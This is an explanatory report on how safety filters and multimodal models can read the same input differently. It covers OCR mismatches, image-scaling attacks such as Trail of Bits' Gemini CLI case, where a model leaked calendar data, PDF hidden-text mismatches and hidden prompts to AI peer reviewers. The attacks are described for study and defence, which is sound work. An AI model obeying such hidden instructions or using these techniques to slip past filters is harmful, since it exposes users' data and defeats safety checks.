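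The medians also don't reflect rare but very large failures. On the Uruguayan pages, Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode had the lowest median error rate, 1.7%. Its mean was 11.2%, slightly worse than two of the older OCR engines, because it read most pages almost perfectly but failed badly on a few. Gardella and colleagues found that vision-language models sometimes skipped large parts of a page or got stuck repeating themselves.

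The two kinds of system also make different mistakes. An OCR engine tends to confuse letters that look alike, while a vision-language model is more likely to replace a word with another that fits the sentence. In an example from Vesalainen and colleagues, Qwen turned "rigorously enforced" into "merely enforced". In the Uruguayan documents, models replaced the names of people and countries with others, mostly where the print was clearly legible. Gardella and colleagues told the models to mark unreadable text as illegible, but many still produced plausible words, which differed between models for the same patch.

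A vision-language model may also correct spelling as it reads. To measure this tendency, Karamolegkou and colleagues altered Greek and Arabic texts and rendered them as clean images. A correct transcription would reproduce the altered text exactly. When the researchers scrambled characters, the median error rate rose by 3 to 6 percentage points for the OCR engines and by 11 to 42 points for the five vision-language models. Changing the order of whole words made little difference to either group. The researchers caution that the models may have been bad at reading unfamiliar sequences of letters, which would give a similar result without any correcting.

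*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) went further and used pages of random letters, which give a reader no context to guess from. The OCR system PaddleOCR-v5 scored 89.5% precision, 4.9 points lower than on ordinary text. Qwen2.5-VL 7B lost 51 points. DeepSeek-OCR, a vision-language model that compresses a page into few visual tokens, fell from 88% to 20% in its smallest mode and from 98% to 62% in a mode with more tokens. It also read the scrambled word "ayreadl" as "already".

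That last error shows why accuracy is the wrong goal for a filter's OCR step. A good OCR engine would have correctly passed "ayreadl" to the text classifier, but the model acted on "already", and the filter has to check the text as the model read it. A classifier that recognises misspelt words reduces the problem. Correcting the transcript first is less reliable. In tests by Karamolegkou and colleagues, automatic correction significantly improved four of seven systems on Greek but made six of seven worse on Arabic. This suggests that a filter would do better to check both the original and corrected transcripts and block the picture if either is harmful.

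Dedicated OCR can also fail. MinerU, which also uses separate stages to find and recognise text, scored below 10% in Liang and colleagues' tests because its first stage treated the entire page as one block. In a filter, this kind of failure could produce a nearly empty transcript, which a text classifier would pass.

These studies are an imperfect guide to screenshots. Most of the scans were old and damaged, and a clean screenshot in a common language should cause far fewer errors. The studies also had the models copy out text, but a model answering a question may use words it would have copied wrongly, or ignore words it would have copied correctly. *Beyond OCR Accuracy* (2026) compared the two approaches on questions about text in degraded images and found that error rates did not consistently predict answer quality, because a system can often work out a misread word from its context. However,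 averages over ordinary documents understate the risk from an attacker, who can search for the unusual pictures on which the two readings differ.

Gardella and colleagues suggest combining several OCR systems if further work confirms that older engines and vision-language models fail in different places. A filter built this way would block a picture if any of the transcripts were harmful. It would catch more harmful pictures but also raise more false alarms, and it would help only if the OCR systems really differed from one another, unlike the model-file scanners that all relied on pickletools.

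### Moderation models that take images directly

A filter can avoid the transcript if it takes the picture itself as input. OpenAI's moderation model, released in September 2024, checks pictures for six categories of harm, but its two categories for advice on illicit acts are among those that remain text-only. According to OpenAI's current guide, a picture sent without text receives a score of 0 in every text-only category.

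This affects the case that OpenAI tested in 2023. A screenshot of a request for illicit advice, sent alone, would score 0 in the illicit category whatever the words. The 0 means that the model did not check, but a developer could easily mistake it for a clean result. An application can tell the difference by reading a field in the response that lists which kinds of input each score covers. To check a picture for illicit advice, a developer would still have to run OCR and submit the transcript as text, as OpenAI did with GPT-4V. OpenAI may protect its own products in other ways.

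It is hard to tell how well the model judges images, even in the categories it supports, because OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) publishes accuracy figures only for text. The figures come from tests run in September 2024 and give the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks harmful examples above harmless ones. Scores ranged from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, with 0.747 for illicit advice.

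Meta's filter, Llama Guard 4, comes closer to meeting LangSec's requirements. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the 12-billion-parameter model has the same vision encoder and tokenizer (the component that divides text into tokens) as Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, the models it is meant to protect. Developers should also give it images in the same resolution and aspect ratio that they send to those models. The filter and the model then start from much the same data, an arrangement similar to Patterson's Dejector. Meta does not mention LangSec, so this comparison is an inference.

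Llama Guard 4 shares an image encoder with Llama 4, but the rest of it is a separate network with its own training, so it can still interpret the same picture differently. Meta also allows developers to use Llama Guard 4 with the older Llama 3 models, but describes the shared encoder only for Llama 4. Llama Guard 4 is designed to judge a picture together with a typed prompt, so a screenshot sent without one falls outside its intended use. Meta optimised it for English and leaves testing in other languages to developers.

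Llama Guard 4 still missed many unsafe answers despite the shared encoder. In Meta's in-house tests, reproduced on NVIDIA's page for the model, it caught 69% of unsafe answers in English text conversations, but only 41% when the conversation contained one image and 61% when it contained several. It wrongly flagged 9% to 11% of safe answers across the three tests. Like most published scores, these do not distinguish misreading the input from misjudging it.

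Newer filters have higher published scores, though on different tests. *SingGuard*'s largest model averaged an F1 of 0.909 on eight benchmarks that combine images and text, ahead of the earlier filter LLaVAShield at 0.884 and the general model GPT-5.1 at 0.835. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a filter that accepts a prompt, an optional image, an optional answer and a policy written by the developer. NVIDIA built it on Google's Gemma 3, so it is presumably a closer match for a Gemma 3 model than for one with a different encoder.

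*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran three safety filters, Llama Guard 4, GuardReasoner-VL and the text-only Qwen3Guard, on the same requests and answers about images, and they often disagreed. Some disagreement is to be expected, since Qwen3Guard could not see the images. The researchers used the disagreements to sort examples into five levels, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe. On two datasets with existing safety labels, the share of unsafe examples rose with each level. An application could similarly use disagreement to pick out doubtful inputs for a slower check.

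A high score still does not prove that a filter has read the picture, because benchmarks of text in images often pair each picture with a standard typed sentence, such as a request to carry out the activity named in the image. A filter could learn to flag that sentence and ignore the image. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Omni-UBench* by pairing such sentences with harmless pictures, sound and video. In a second test they replaced harmful inputs with blank images, silent audio or other placeholders, which a filter should pass because they contain nothing unsafe. They evaluated 15 models, including eight dedicated filters, and found that existing filters raised substantial numbers of false alarms in both tests. These filters also had trouble recognising harmful intent hidden across text and other kinds of input.

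Both tests are easy to repeat. If a filter blocks a harmful screenshot and still blocks it with the picture blanked out, the words in the picture did not determine the verdict.

### The same prompts in seven languages

OpenAI's screenshot test compared typed text with pictures of text. Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, made the same comparison in seven languages. They drew three samples of 140 prompts, covering seven kinds of harm, from AttaQ, a public set of 1,402 adversarial prompts in English. They translated these into six other languages and gave each prompt to three models, both as typed text and as an image. Each image showed one line of black type on a white background, with no typed text alongside. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was harmful, and the researchers checked some of its judgements by hand.

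The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for typed prompts and for the same prompts as images. The tests took place in June 2025, and OpenAI has released much newer models since then.

| Language | GPT-4.1 mini: typed / image | Llama 4 Scout: typed / image | Qwen2-VL 72B: typed / image |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 / 5 | 11 / 4 | 2 / 3 |
| Spanish | 1 / 10 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 |
| French | 1 / 13 | 4 / 8 | 1 / 4 |
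| German | 2 / 19 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 7 |
| Czech | 1 / 15 | 4 / 19 | 2 / 22 |
| Slovenian | 2 / 21 | 5 / 22 | 9 / 29 |
| Valencian | 1 / 32 | 3 / 6 | 5 / 16 |

Images produced more harmful answers than typed prompts in 19 of the 21 comparisons. The clearest exception was Llama 4 Scout in English, which gave fewer harmful answers to images. GPT-4.1 mini is the most revealing case because it gave harmful answers to typed prompts only 1% or 2% of the time in every language. Its safeguards for typed text had carried over to Slovenian and Valencian, but they worked much less well when the same sentence was in an image.

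Poor translation is unlikely to explain this, since the typed and pictured versions used the same translation. It could explain part of the difference between languages, and the researchers did not control for it. They also added a jailbreak instruction as typed text. For GPT-4.1 mini, this usually made the image prompts less successful, perhaps because the instruction itself made the model more likely to refuse.

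These results concern the models' own refusals, along with any safeguards the companies ran behind their interfaces. They do not cover a separate OCR filter, but they strengthen the case for one, because if a model refuses less reliably when text is in a picture, the check in front of it matters more. Derner and Batistič recommend OCR filters, among other measures, so that existing text moderation can examine the words.

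An OCR tool would probably have read these clean images correctly, at least in the languages it supports, so the outcome would depend on how well the text classifier handled Slovenian or Valencian. A classifier trained mainly on English could misjudge a harmful request and let it through even with a perfect transcript. OpenAI put considerable work into multilingual performance for its 2024 moderation model, which scored 42% higher than its predecessor in an internal test of 40 languages, with some of the largest gains in Telugu, Bengali and Marathi.

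All seven languages use the Latin alphabet, so the experiment leaves out the scripts where OCR is weakest. For a language such as Arabic, the OCR engine and the classifier could both fail on the same prompt, and a builder would need to test each separately.

### Speech screened through transcripts

Screening speech through a transcript uses the same design as screening images through OCR. Speech recognition software transcribes the recording, and a text classifier checks the transcript. By analogy with OCR, the transcript may lose tone of voice, overlapping speakers and background sounds, and may be less accurate for some accents and languages.

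Checking a transcript can create a mismatch when the model takes audio directly, because the model may interpret the sound differently from the transcript. OpenAI's moderation model does not classify audio, so a developer who wants to use it with such a model has to rely on a transcript. Some voice assistants instead convert speech to text first and pass only the text to a language model. If the filter checks that same text, everything from the recording that reaches the model also reaches the filter.

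The alternative is a filter that processes the recording itself. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that was trained on 181,000 examples of text, images, video and audio and designed to reason before giving a verdict. Both this filter and the earlier OmniGuard were built on Qwen2.5-Omni, so either should be a fairly close match for an application that runs on that model.

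## Images resized between the check and the model

A filter and a model can receive the same file but work from different pictures if the software in front of one of them shrinks it. Consider a row of eight grey pixels, where 0 is black and 255 is white:

0, 200, 200, 200, 0, 200, 200, 200

At full size this is a light row with two thin dark marks. One program shrinks it to two pixels by keeping every fourth pixel, starting from the first, and gets 0, 0, which is black. Another averages each block of four and gets 150, 150, a medium grey, since (0 + 200 + 200 + 200) / 4 = 150. A third also keeps every fourth pixel but starts from the second, and gets 200, 200. If the filter and the model use different programs, the filter may approve a light row while the model receives a black one.

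Keeping every fourth pixel is a form of sampling. The pattern in this row repeats every four pixels, so the program takes only one sample per repeat and gets 0, 0, the same result as for a solid black row. Engineers call this effect aliasing. According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, a program must take at least two samples per repeat of the finest pattern in the picture to avoid it. Aliasing can happen by accident in pictures of brickwork or woven cloth, but an attacker can also cause it deliberately, because only the sampled pixels affect the result.

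### How much of the picture a resizer ignores

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced these attacks to two numbers. The scaling ratio, β, is the original width divided by the reduced width. The kernel width, σ, is the number of neighbouring pixels, measured along one side, that the program combines into each new pixel. The program moves β pixels along the original for each new pixel, so it skips some whenever σ is smaller than β. If both numbers are the same horizontally and vertically, the share of original pixels that the program uses is at most

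r = (σ / β)²

or all of them if this exceeds 1. For a picture shrunk to a quarter of its width and height by copying single pixels, β is 4 and σ is 1, so the program uses one pixel in 16.

The sender can increase β by uploading a larger picture. Doubling both dimensions divides the share of pixels used by four if σ stays fixed. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three widely used libraries and found that σ was often fixed. The table gives the widths they found and the largest share of pixels each method could use when β is 8, calculated from the formula.

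| Method | σ in OpenCV and TensorFlow | σ in Pillow | Share used in OpenCV and TensorFlow | Share used in Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2β | 6.3% | 100% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4β | 25% | 100% |
| Area averaging | β | β | 100% | 100% |

The shares in the bilinear and bicubic rows overstate the influence of most pixels, because those methods give little weight to pixels near the edge of the window.

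Two programs can therefore both use "bilinear" scaling and still produce different pictures, and a builder who compares only the names of the settings will miss the difference. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues examined, Pillow would have used every pixel when resizing an image for the filter, while OpenCV would have ignored at least 15 of every 16 when resizing the same image for the model.

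### Averaging and repair

Quiring and colleagues tested pictures altered so that they shrank into a picture of something else. They resized these with the three libraries and then ran them through VGG19, an image-recognition network that takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Almost every altered picture produced the intended result, but many were visibly altered at full size, so the researchers asked 36 people what they saw. Most people missed the embedded picture with OpenCV and TensorFlow once the scaling ratio exceeded 5, but they always noticed it with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, because the attack had to change so many pixels.

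Area averaging, which gives every pixel in a block equal weight, protected well for the same reason. The researchers designed new attacks against it, and all of them produced the intended small picture, but they overwrote so much of the original that the embedded picture was visible at full size every time. Averaging therefore helps only if someone or something checks the full-size picture, because a sender can still control the small one.

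Averaging also leaves traces of the altered pixels. In the toy row, it gives 150 although most of the row is 200. Quiring and colleagues' other defence repairs the picture before resizing. It replaces each pixel that the resizer will use with the median of its neighbours, leaving out any neighbours that the resizer will also use. In the toy row, this changes each 0 to 200, so sampling gives 200, 200.

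The median repair stopped every standard attack in the tests, and VGG19 went back to recognising the original subject in at least 99.6% of the altered pictures. The repair left VGG19's answers unchanged on about 99% of ordinary pictures. An attacker who knew about the repair could get around it only by changing so many neighbouring pixels that the alteration became obvious. These results are for photographs of objects, and a median repair could erase thin pen strokes or small print, so a service that reads documents would need to test it separately.

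### Detecting altered pictures

A service may also want to know that someone has attacked it, which repairing a picture does not reveal. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) compares two approaches to detection. The first looks for peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum, which describes the picture as a sum of repeating waves. The altered pixels sit at even intervals, so the peaks appear at predictable places. The second examines the pixels themselves, for example by shrinking the picture, enlarging it again and measuring how much the result differs from the original.

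When the attack replaced the whole picture, the best method of each kind detected it with at least 99.8% accuracy. When the attack changed only a small patch, accuracy fell to 90% for the frequency approach and 76% for the pixel approach. Half the test pictures were unaltered, so guessing would have scored 50%. A line of text hidden in a large photograph is probably more like the small-patch attack, so the lower figures are more relevant to a safety filter.

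The ranking reversed against attackers who knew about the detector. These attackers added false peaks to the spectrum, which cut one frequency method's accuracy from 100% to 62% while the attack still worked almost every time. Quiring, Müller and Rieck concluded that the pixel approach would hold up better against whole-picture attacks, because enlarging a picture uses every pixel and leaves no unused ones in which to hide a change. They based this on the libraries' code and earlier tests of the median repair, not on a new attack. They recommend combining both approaches with prevention.

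### Text that survives averaging

Averaging does not remove hidden content made of broad areas of light and dark. It dilutes the dark pixels in the toy row only because there are few of them. Large, faint letters spread across a busy texture keep their shape after averaging, and may become easier to read once the texture is gone.

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 300 such pictures on four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. A test counted as a success when a model reported the hidden text in a smaller copy but not at 512 by 512 pixels. The average success rate was 58.75% at 64 by 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. Of the three models compared earlier, LLaVA-1.5 has the smallest input size, 336, so the effect would matter most where software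 makes thumbnails or compresses pictures heavily.

Reading the text also rarely led a model to follow it. When Zhao and colleagues placed the pictures on web pages that AI agents were browsing, about 4% of the runs led to an action that served the attacker, compared with about 2% for a baseline set of pictures.

In a separate test with an open model, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% with area averaging. JPEG compression, blurring and random masking made no real difference either. A detector called ScaleGuard worked better. It compares the full-size picture with nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three resizing methods, and rejects the picture if text that is absent at full size appears consistently in the copies. This reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% when the attacker had trained against the detector.

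These figures depend partly on the rule for scoring answers. Under a stricter rule, only 15.7% of the attacks succeeded without ScaleGuard and 5.7% with it. ScaleGuard rejected none of 70 harmless pictures in the main test, though a test that small cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of a few percent.

ScaleGuard tries nine copies because it has no information about which one the model will receive, so a builder who has that information can check that copy alone.

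### The Trail of Bits disclosure

In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits showed that resizing images could cause harm in commercial products. Its *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes pictures that looked harmless at full size but contained readable instructions after the product shrank them. This is a form of prompt injection, in which the model treats instructions in third-party content as if they came from the user.

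The attack worked on Gemini CLI (Google's command-line tool), Gemini's web interface, the Gemini API used through another command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI product from another company. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size picture while the model received the reduced one. Gemini CLI showed no preview, so the user could not see the difference.

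The most serious result also depended on a permission setting. The researchers connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that lets software act in other applications. They used the default configuration for Zapier's server, which set "trust=True" and so approved every tool call without asking the user. After the user uploaded the picture, the model followed the hidden instructions and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

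The two main accounts of the disclosure, by Trail of Bits and SecurityWeek (*AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack*), include neither Google's position nor any report of a fix. Developers who rely on these products should therefore test the current version before assuming the behaviour has changed.

Keeping the resizing method secret would not have prevented the attack. Trail of Bits worked out each product's method by sending it test patterns, such as checkerboards and slanted edges, and studying the distortions. The researchers also advised against looking for the least vulnerable resizing algorithm, partly because less common algorithms can be attacked too.

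### Which fixes close the gap

Trail of Bits recommended showing users the picture the model actually receives, even in command-line and programming tools. It also recommended requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in a picture can start a sensitive action. It considered systematic protections of this kind the strongest defence because they limit the damage from any prompt injection, whether or not resizing is involved.

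Both measures are designed for cases where the user is the victim. A safety filter also has to deal with users who made the picture and would immediately approve both the preview and the action. A preview also achieves little in an automated system where nobody looks at it. The useful fixes for a filter are therefore those that make the check and the model work from the same picture.

Trail of Bits' simplest suggestion was to avoid downscaling and limit the dimensions of uploads. If no software resizes the image after the check, resizing cannot cause a mismatch. The limit has to match the size at which the model's own software starts to resize, which may be inconvenient, since a phone photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels is far too large for a model that works at 896 by 896. The user's app can safely shrink the photograph before uploading it, because the filter and the model then both receive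 the smaller file.

A builder could instead accept large files, resize each one once, and give the same pixels to both the filter and the model. Meta's advice to send images to Llama Guard 4 at the same resolution as to the main model is a step in this direction. But if the filter's software then shrinks the picture again to fit its own network, the filter and the model still process different pixels. Cutting the picture into tiles could avoid this second reduction. A picture of 896 by 896 pixels makes four tiles of 448 by 448, though the tiles would need to overlap so that no word is cut in half.

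Checking the reduced copy is harder when another company runs the model, because the developer may never see that copy. If the provider documents a size that it leaves unchanged, the developer can resize to that size before the check. Otherwise the developer has to imitate the provider's resizer, much as Ptacek and Newsham's network monitor had to imitate the host. Trail of Bits found that libraries implement the same resizing algorithm with different smoothing and alignment, which makes exact imitation difficult.

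### A parser differential in pixels

Resizing is the closest match to a classic parser differential among the multimodal cases, although this comparison is an inference and does not come from LangSec's own writings. Split each reading into two steps, where s is the resizing and g is the recognition that follows:

r_F(x) = g_F(s_F(x)) and r_M(x) = g_M(s_M(x))

Both s_F and s_M are ordinary deterministic programs. They start from one file and select different data from it, as Android's verifier and extractor did. A builder can detect a mismatch by running both on the same file and comparing the results pixel by pixel, without having to interpret how a neural network processes the image. The builder can also make the two steps identical by using one program for both. Quiring and colleagues similarly explained that their defences worked, when so many others in machine learning had failed, because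 image scaling has a well-defined structure that deep networks lack.

The two resizers can produce different results without either having a bug, just as Go and Django can read different values from the same web address. No standard specifies whether the toy row must become 0, 0 or 150, 150.

Even if s_F and s_M are identical, g_F and g_M may still differ, and an attacker can still exploit the model's own weaknesses. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) found that most existing scaling defences were ineffective against attacks that jointly targeted the resizer and the model behind it. Zhao and colleagues' pictures also depend on recognition, since the letters were present at full size but the models failed to report them.

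Resizing is only one of the steps that turn a file into a picture. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (2026) describes an earlier attack, AlphaDog, that used transparency to make the displayed picture differ from the colour values that a model processed. The paper itself is about the gain map, extra data in a picture file that sets how much a high-dynamic-range (HDR) screen brightens each area. A filter that checks only the base picture can assess it correctly and still miss what the HDR screen shows. Here a person sees the unchecked version, so giving the filter the model's exact pixels would not help. An application that publishes pictures could instead discard the uploaded file and publish a new one made only from the pixels that the filter checked.

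## Documents whose hidden text differs from the visible page

A PDF file carries its words both as a rendered page, which a viewer draws as shapes, and as stored text, the characters a program gets when it searches or copies from the file. People read the rendered page, while many AI services read the stored text.

*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains how the text extracted from a PDF can differ from the visible page. A PDF stores a numeric code for each character. To draw the page, a viewer looks up the code's shape in the font. To extract text, a program can look up the same code in a separate table of Unicode characters (Unicode is the standard numbering of characters in the world's scripts). The table lets search and accessibility tools work with unusual fonts. The PDF standard does not require the shape and the character to match.

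Liu and Ming confirmed 25 kinds of mismatch and sorted them into four families.

| Family | How the two versions differ | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Colour, size, position or a covering object keeps stored words from showing on the page | 11 |
| Font decoding | The font lacks information, so each extraction program guesses the characters in its own way | 8 |
| Replacement text | The file assigns characters that differ from the shapes on the page | 3 |
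| Reading order | The words are the same, but their stored order differs from their order on the page | 3 |

A filter that looks only for hidden text will miss the other 14, because in those files the visible words themselves come out differently.

Web pages can also contain text that the browser doesn't show. Style rules can make text invisible, and *CrackedPDFs* (2026) notes that comments in a page's code don't appear in the browser but can remain in the raw text that a model receives. *PhantomLint* (2025), which describes a detector for hidden instructions, lists white lettering, tiny type and text outside the page area among the common ways to hide text. Unicode also includes characters that are invisible by design.

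### Instructions to AI reviewers

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (July 2025) reported that 17 papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post work before peer review, contained instructions telling AI tools to review them favourably. The authors had hidden the instructions from human readers by using white text or extremely small type. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science.

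Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, repeated the search and found 18 manuscripts with hidden instructions. Ten had instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline of the whole review, including which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin ran the same searches on four other preprint servers and found nothing. Lin treats 18 as a minimum, because authors could have hidden instructions in the version sent to reviewers and removed them before posting the paper.

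Authors who spoke to Nikkei Asia disagreed about whether hiding prompts in papers was wrong. An associate professor at KAIST in South Korea called the hidden prompt inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn from a conference. A professor at Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI where conferences forbid it.

Lin rejects the second explanation, that the instructions were a trap. He argues that a real trap would use a neutral instruction, or an absurd one such as reviewing a different paper, and would not benefit the author, whereas all 18 instructions did. This is persuasive about the instructions but less so about motives, since the near-identical wording suggests that some authors copied a template. The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* traced the practice to a social media post by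 a researcher at Nvidia.

Neither Nikkei Asia nor Lin shows that any of these papers received a better review as a result. Lin cites an experiment in which this kind of manipulation raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own tests, hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism.

### How conferences responded

The KAIST paper was due to appear at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). On 11 July 2025 the organisers added a statement to ICML's *Publication Ethics* page calling such prompts scientific misconduct. ICML had forbidden reviewers to use language models, but the organisers said this did not excuse the authors, just as a rule against accepting bribes does not excuse offering them. They found a handful of cases among the accepted papers and reported them to the conference's oversight committee and board. They did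 not reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away.

The statement allowed hidden prompts that detect AI use, and ICML used them itself the next year. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers put invisible text in every submitted PDF, instructing any language model to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, in its review. The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. After checking each case by hand, ICML rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were among those 506.

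The trap works only if the model reads the PDF's stored text. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, and the organisers thought the result might depend on how a model read the PDF. This suggests that a service that read only the rendered page would miss instructions hidden by dishonest authors, but would also miss the organisers' instruction, which would disable the trap.

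NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, did the same in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer noticed the instructions because he sometimes converts PDFs to Word files, which made some of the hidden text visible. He initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had added the text. The organisers told reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers. Auer objected that the trap treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reported "overwhelming support" for it among researchers.

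arXiv tightened its rules too, but for a different problem. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as invented references, risk a year's suspension.

### When the check is a person

A filter that scans only typed text cannot detect words in a picture. Peer review had the reverse problem, because the model received written instructions that human readers could not see on the page. A simple text filter could have caught many of these instructions, since they used nearly the same wording.

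One anti-pattern in the survey by Ali and Smith covers differentials between people and computers. In one example, a PDF viewer reports that a document is signed, but the user cannot easily tell whether someone changed it after the signing. That user sees everything relevant but may still draw the wrong conclusion. The 18 papers differ because they contain hidden text, so a reviewer who understood the visible page perfectly might still not know what the model had received.

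Trojan Source, another case in the survey, is a closer match. Unicode has invisible characters that switch the direction of text, which are needed for mixing Arabic or Hebrew with English. A code editor applies these characters when it displays a program, so the code can appear in a different order from the one in the file. The compiler, which turns source code into a working program, uses the order in the file. A programmer can therefore approve code that looks harmless but compiles into something else.

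LangSec authors von Hippel and Miyazono describe hidden Unicode characters in configuration files that trick AI systems into writing malicious code. They call this a classic language-theoretic vulnerability because the person and the machine interpret the file differently. Their example concerns text files, so applying it to rendered pages is an inference.

A strict recogniser could reject direction-switching characters in source code, much as a certificate authority could reject a null byte in a website name. Programmers who write comments in Arabic or Hebrew might need an exception. The recogniser could not reject the hidden instructions in the manuscripts this way, because each is an ordinary sentence in a valid PDF and no grammar separates it from the rest of the paper. To find them, the check has to compare the stored text with the visible page.

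Liu and Ming state the goal of that comparison in terms close to LangSec's. Extraction is sound if it adds nothing important to the visible page and contradicts nothing important on it, and complete if it omits nothing that would change the result of the user's task. Extraction that includes a hidden instruction is unsound. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, gives an example of incomplete extraction from a manual whose footer states a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi. Some extraction programs skip footers, so a model can summarise the manual without mentioning the limit.

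### Which version AI services read

In March 2026 Liu and Ming tested seven commercial AI services with one-page PDFs whose stored text differed from the visible page. The documents contained no instructions to the model. The researchers asked for a summary or a short answer, and counted a mismatch as exposed if the service gave the stored version at least once in ten attempts. Each service exposed between 12 and 21 of the 25 mismatches. In 1,260 control runs without a mismatch, no service produced the false version.

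The text-extraction software mattered more than the model. Three Anthropic models of different capability exposed the same 15 mismatches, while GPT-5.4 exposed 21 through OpenAI's service and 17 through Microsoft's Azure.

Li found similar problems in Office files in October 2026. The study tested four chat assistants and four coding agents with five kinds of misleading document. Each system was vulnerable to at least one kind, and the attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials. The most effective document was a spreadsheet with no hidden text. It stored a total of 1,000,000 but displayed $1,000, because a number format divided the value by a thousand. Seven of the eight systems reported the stored value in at least nine of ten trials. However, 1,000,000 would be the correct total in an honest spreadsheet that used the same format in a column labelled "thousands".

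The misleading documents worked in 80% of trials with Claude's chat assistant but in 24% with Claude Code, a coding agent that unpacked the files and examined their parts. When Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only the extracted text from four of the documents, all three gave the misleading answer every time. A more capable model would not fix this, because the extracted text does not include the visible version.

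### Rendering the page for both readers

The most direct fix is to render each page as an image, discard the stored text, and give the same image to the check and the model. Hidden passages and false character tables have no effect because neither the check nor the model receives them. The image is a common form for both, like the output of a traffic normaliser.

Liu and Ming found that Gemini's web chat exposed none of the 25 mismatches in documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, which suggests that it was reading rendered pages. At 120 pages it exposed 21. They suspect that it switched to text extraction to save money. It did not notify the user of the change.

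Different programs can also render the same file differently. Li rendered 26 slide layouts with LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look, and they disagreed on one. One of these programs also misread the number format in the budget spreadsheet. The service should therefore render the file once and use that image for both the check and the model. A human checker needs to see the same image, since their own viewer might show something else.

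A person and a model may notice different things in the same image. Very small or faint text may survive rendering, and a model might read it when a person overlooks it. Li left tests of the rendering method on such text to future work.

### What rendering costs

Rendering a document is slower and more expensive than inspecting the file directly. Li estimates that extracting text costs about a hundredth as much as rendering a document and having a vision-language model read it, and the difference grows with the number of pages. In Liu and Ming's tests on academic papers, rendering and OCR took more than 20 seconds per PDF, while a scanner that examined the file's structure took less than 0.3 seconds.

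The effect of using page images instead of text on accuracy depends on the model and the task. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions about 191 documents, supplied either as text or as page images. On the original questions, scores with images were between 93% and 102% of the scores with text. When a question required combining two passages, Qwen3-VL-8B's image score fell to 62% of its text score and GPT-5-nano's to 89%, while the other four models stayed between 97% and 103%.

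Rendering text as an image may harm exact copying more. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) had models fix software bugs with every tool output rendered as an image. The success rate fell by 9 to 10 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini but did not change for Kimi-K2.6.

None of these studies measured the effects on accessibility. Screen readers speak a document's stored text aloud, so a blind reviewer might hear a hidden instruction that a sighted colleague would miss. If the service distributes only images, the blind reviewer loses access to the document. If it keeps the original text for the reviewer and gives the model an image, the reviewer and the model again receive different versions. A possible compromise is to run OCR on the image and attach the result as new stored text, though this adds the OCR tool's errors.

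Zhang and colleagues found that models were less likely to obey instructions in third-party content when that content was rendered as an image. On one benchmark, the success rate of a fixed set of attacks fell from 75% to 0% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 98% to 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers attribute the difference to training, which mostly teaches models to follow typed instructions and to describe images or answer questions about them.

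The protection is uneven. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B still obeyed 78% of image-based instructions to replace its answer with a fixed phrase. Enlarging the type or the page made such instructions more effective. For two simpler kinds of instruction, trying several wordings largely removed the advantage of images for Qwen and Gemini, but not for GPT-5-nano.

A service that renders uploaded documents as images may be safer from hidden instructions but depend more on its filter to catch harmful requests. Models in Derner and Batistič's tests usually gave more harmful answers when a request arrived as an image. Zhang and colleagues consider these effects compatible, because following instructions and refusing harmful requests are separate behaviours, and both are weaker with images.

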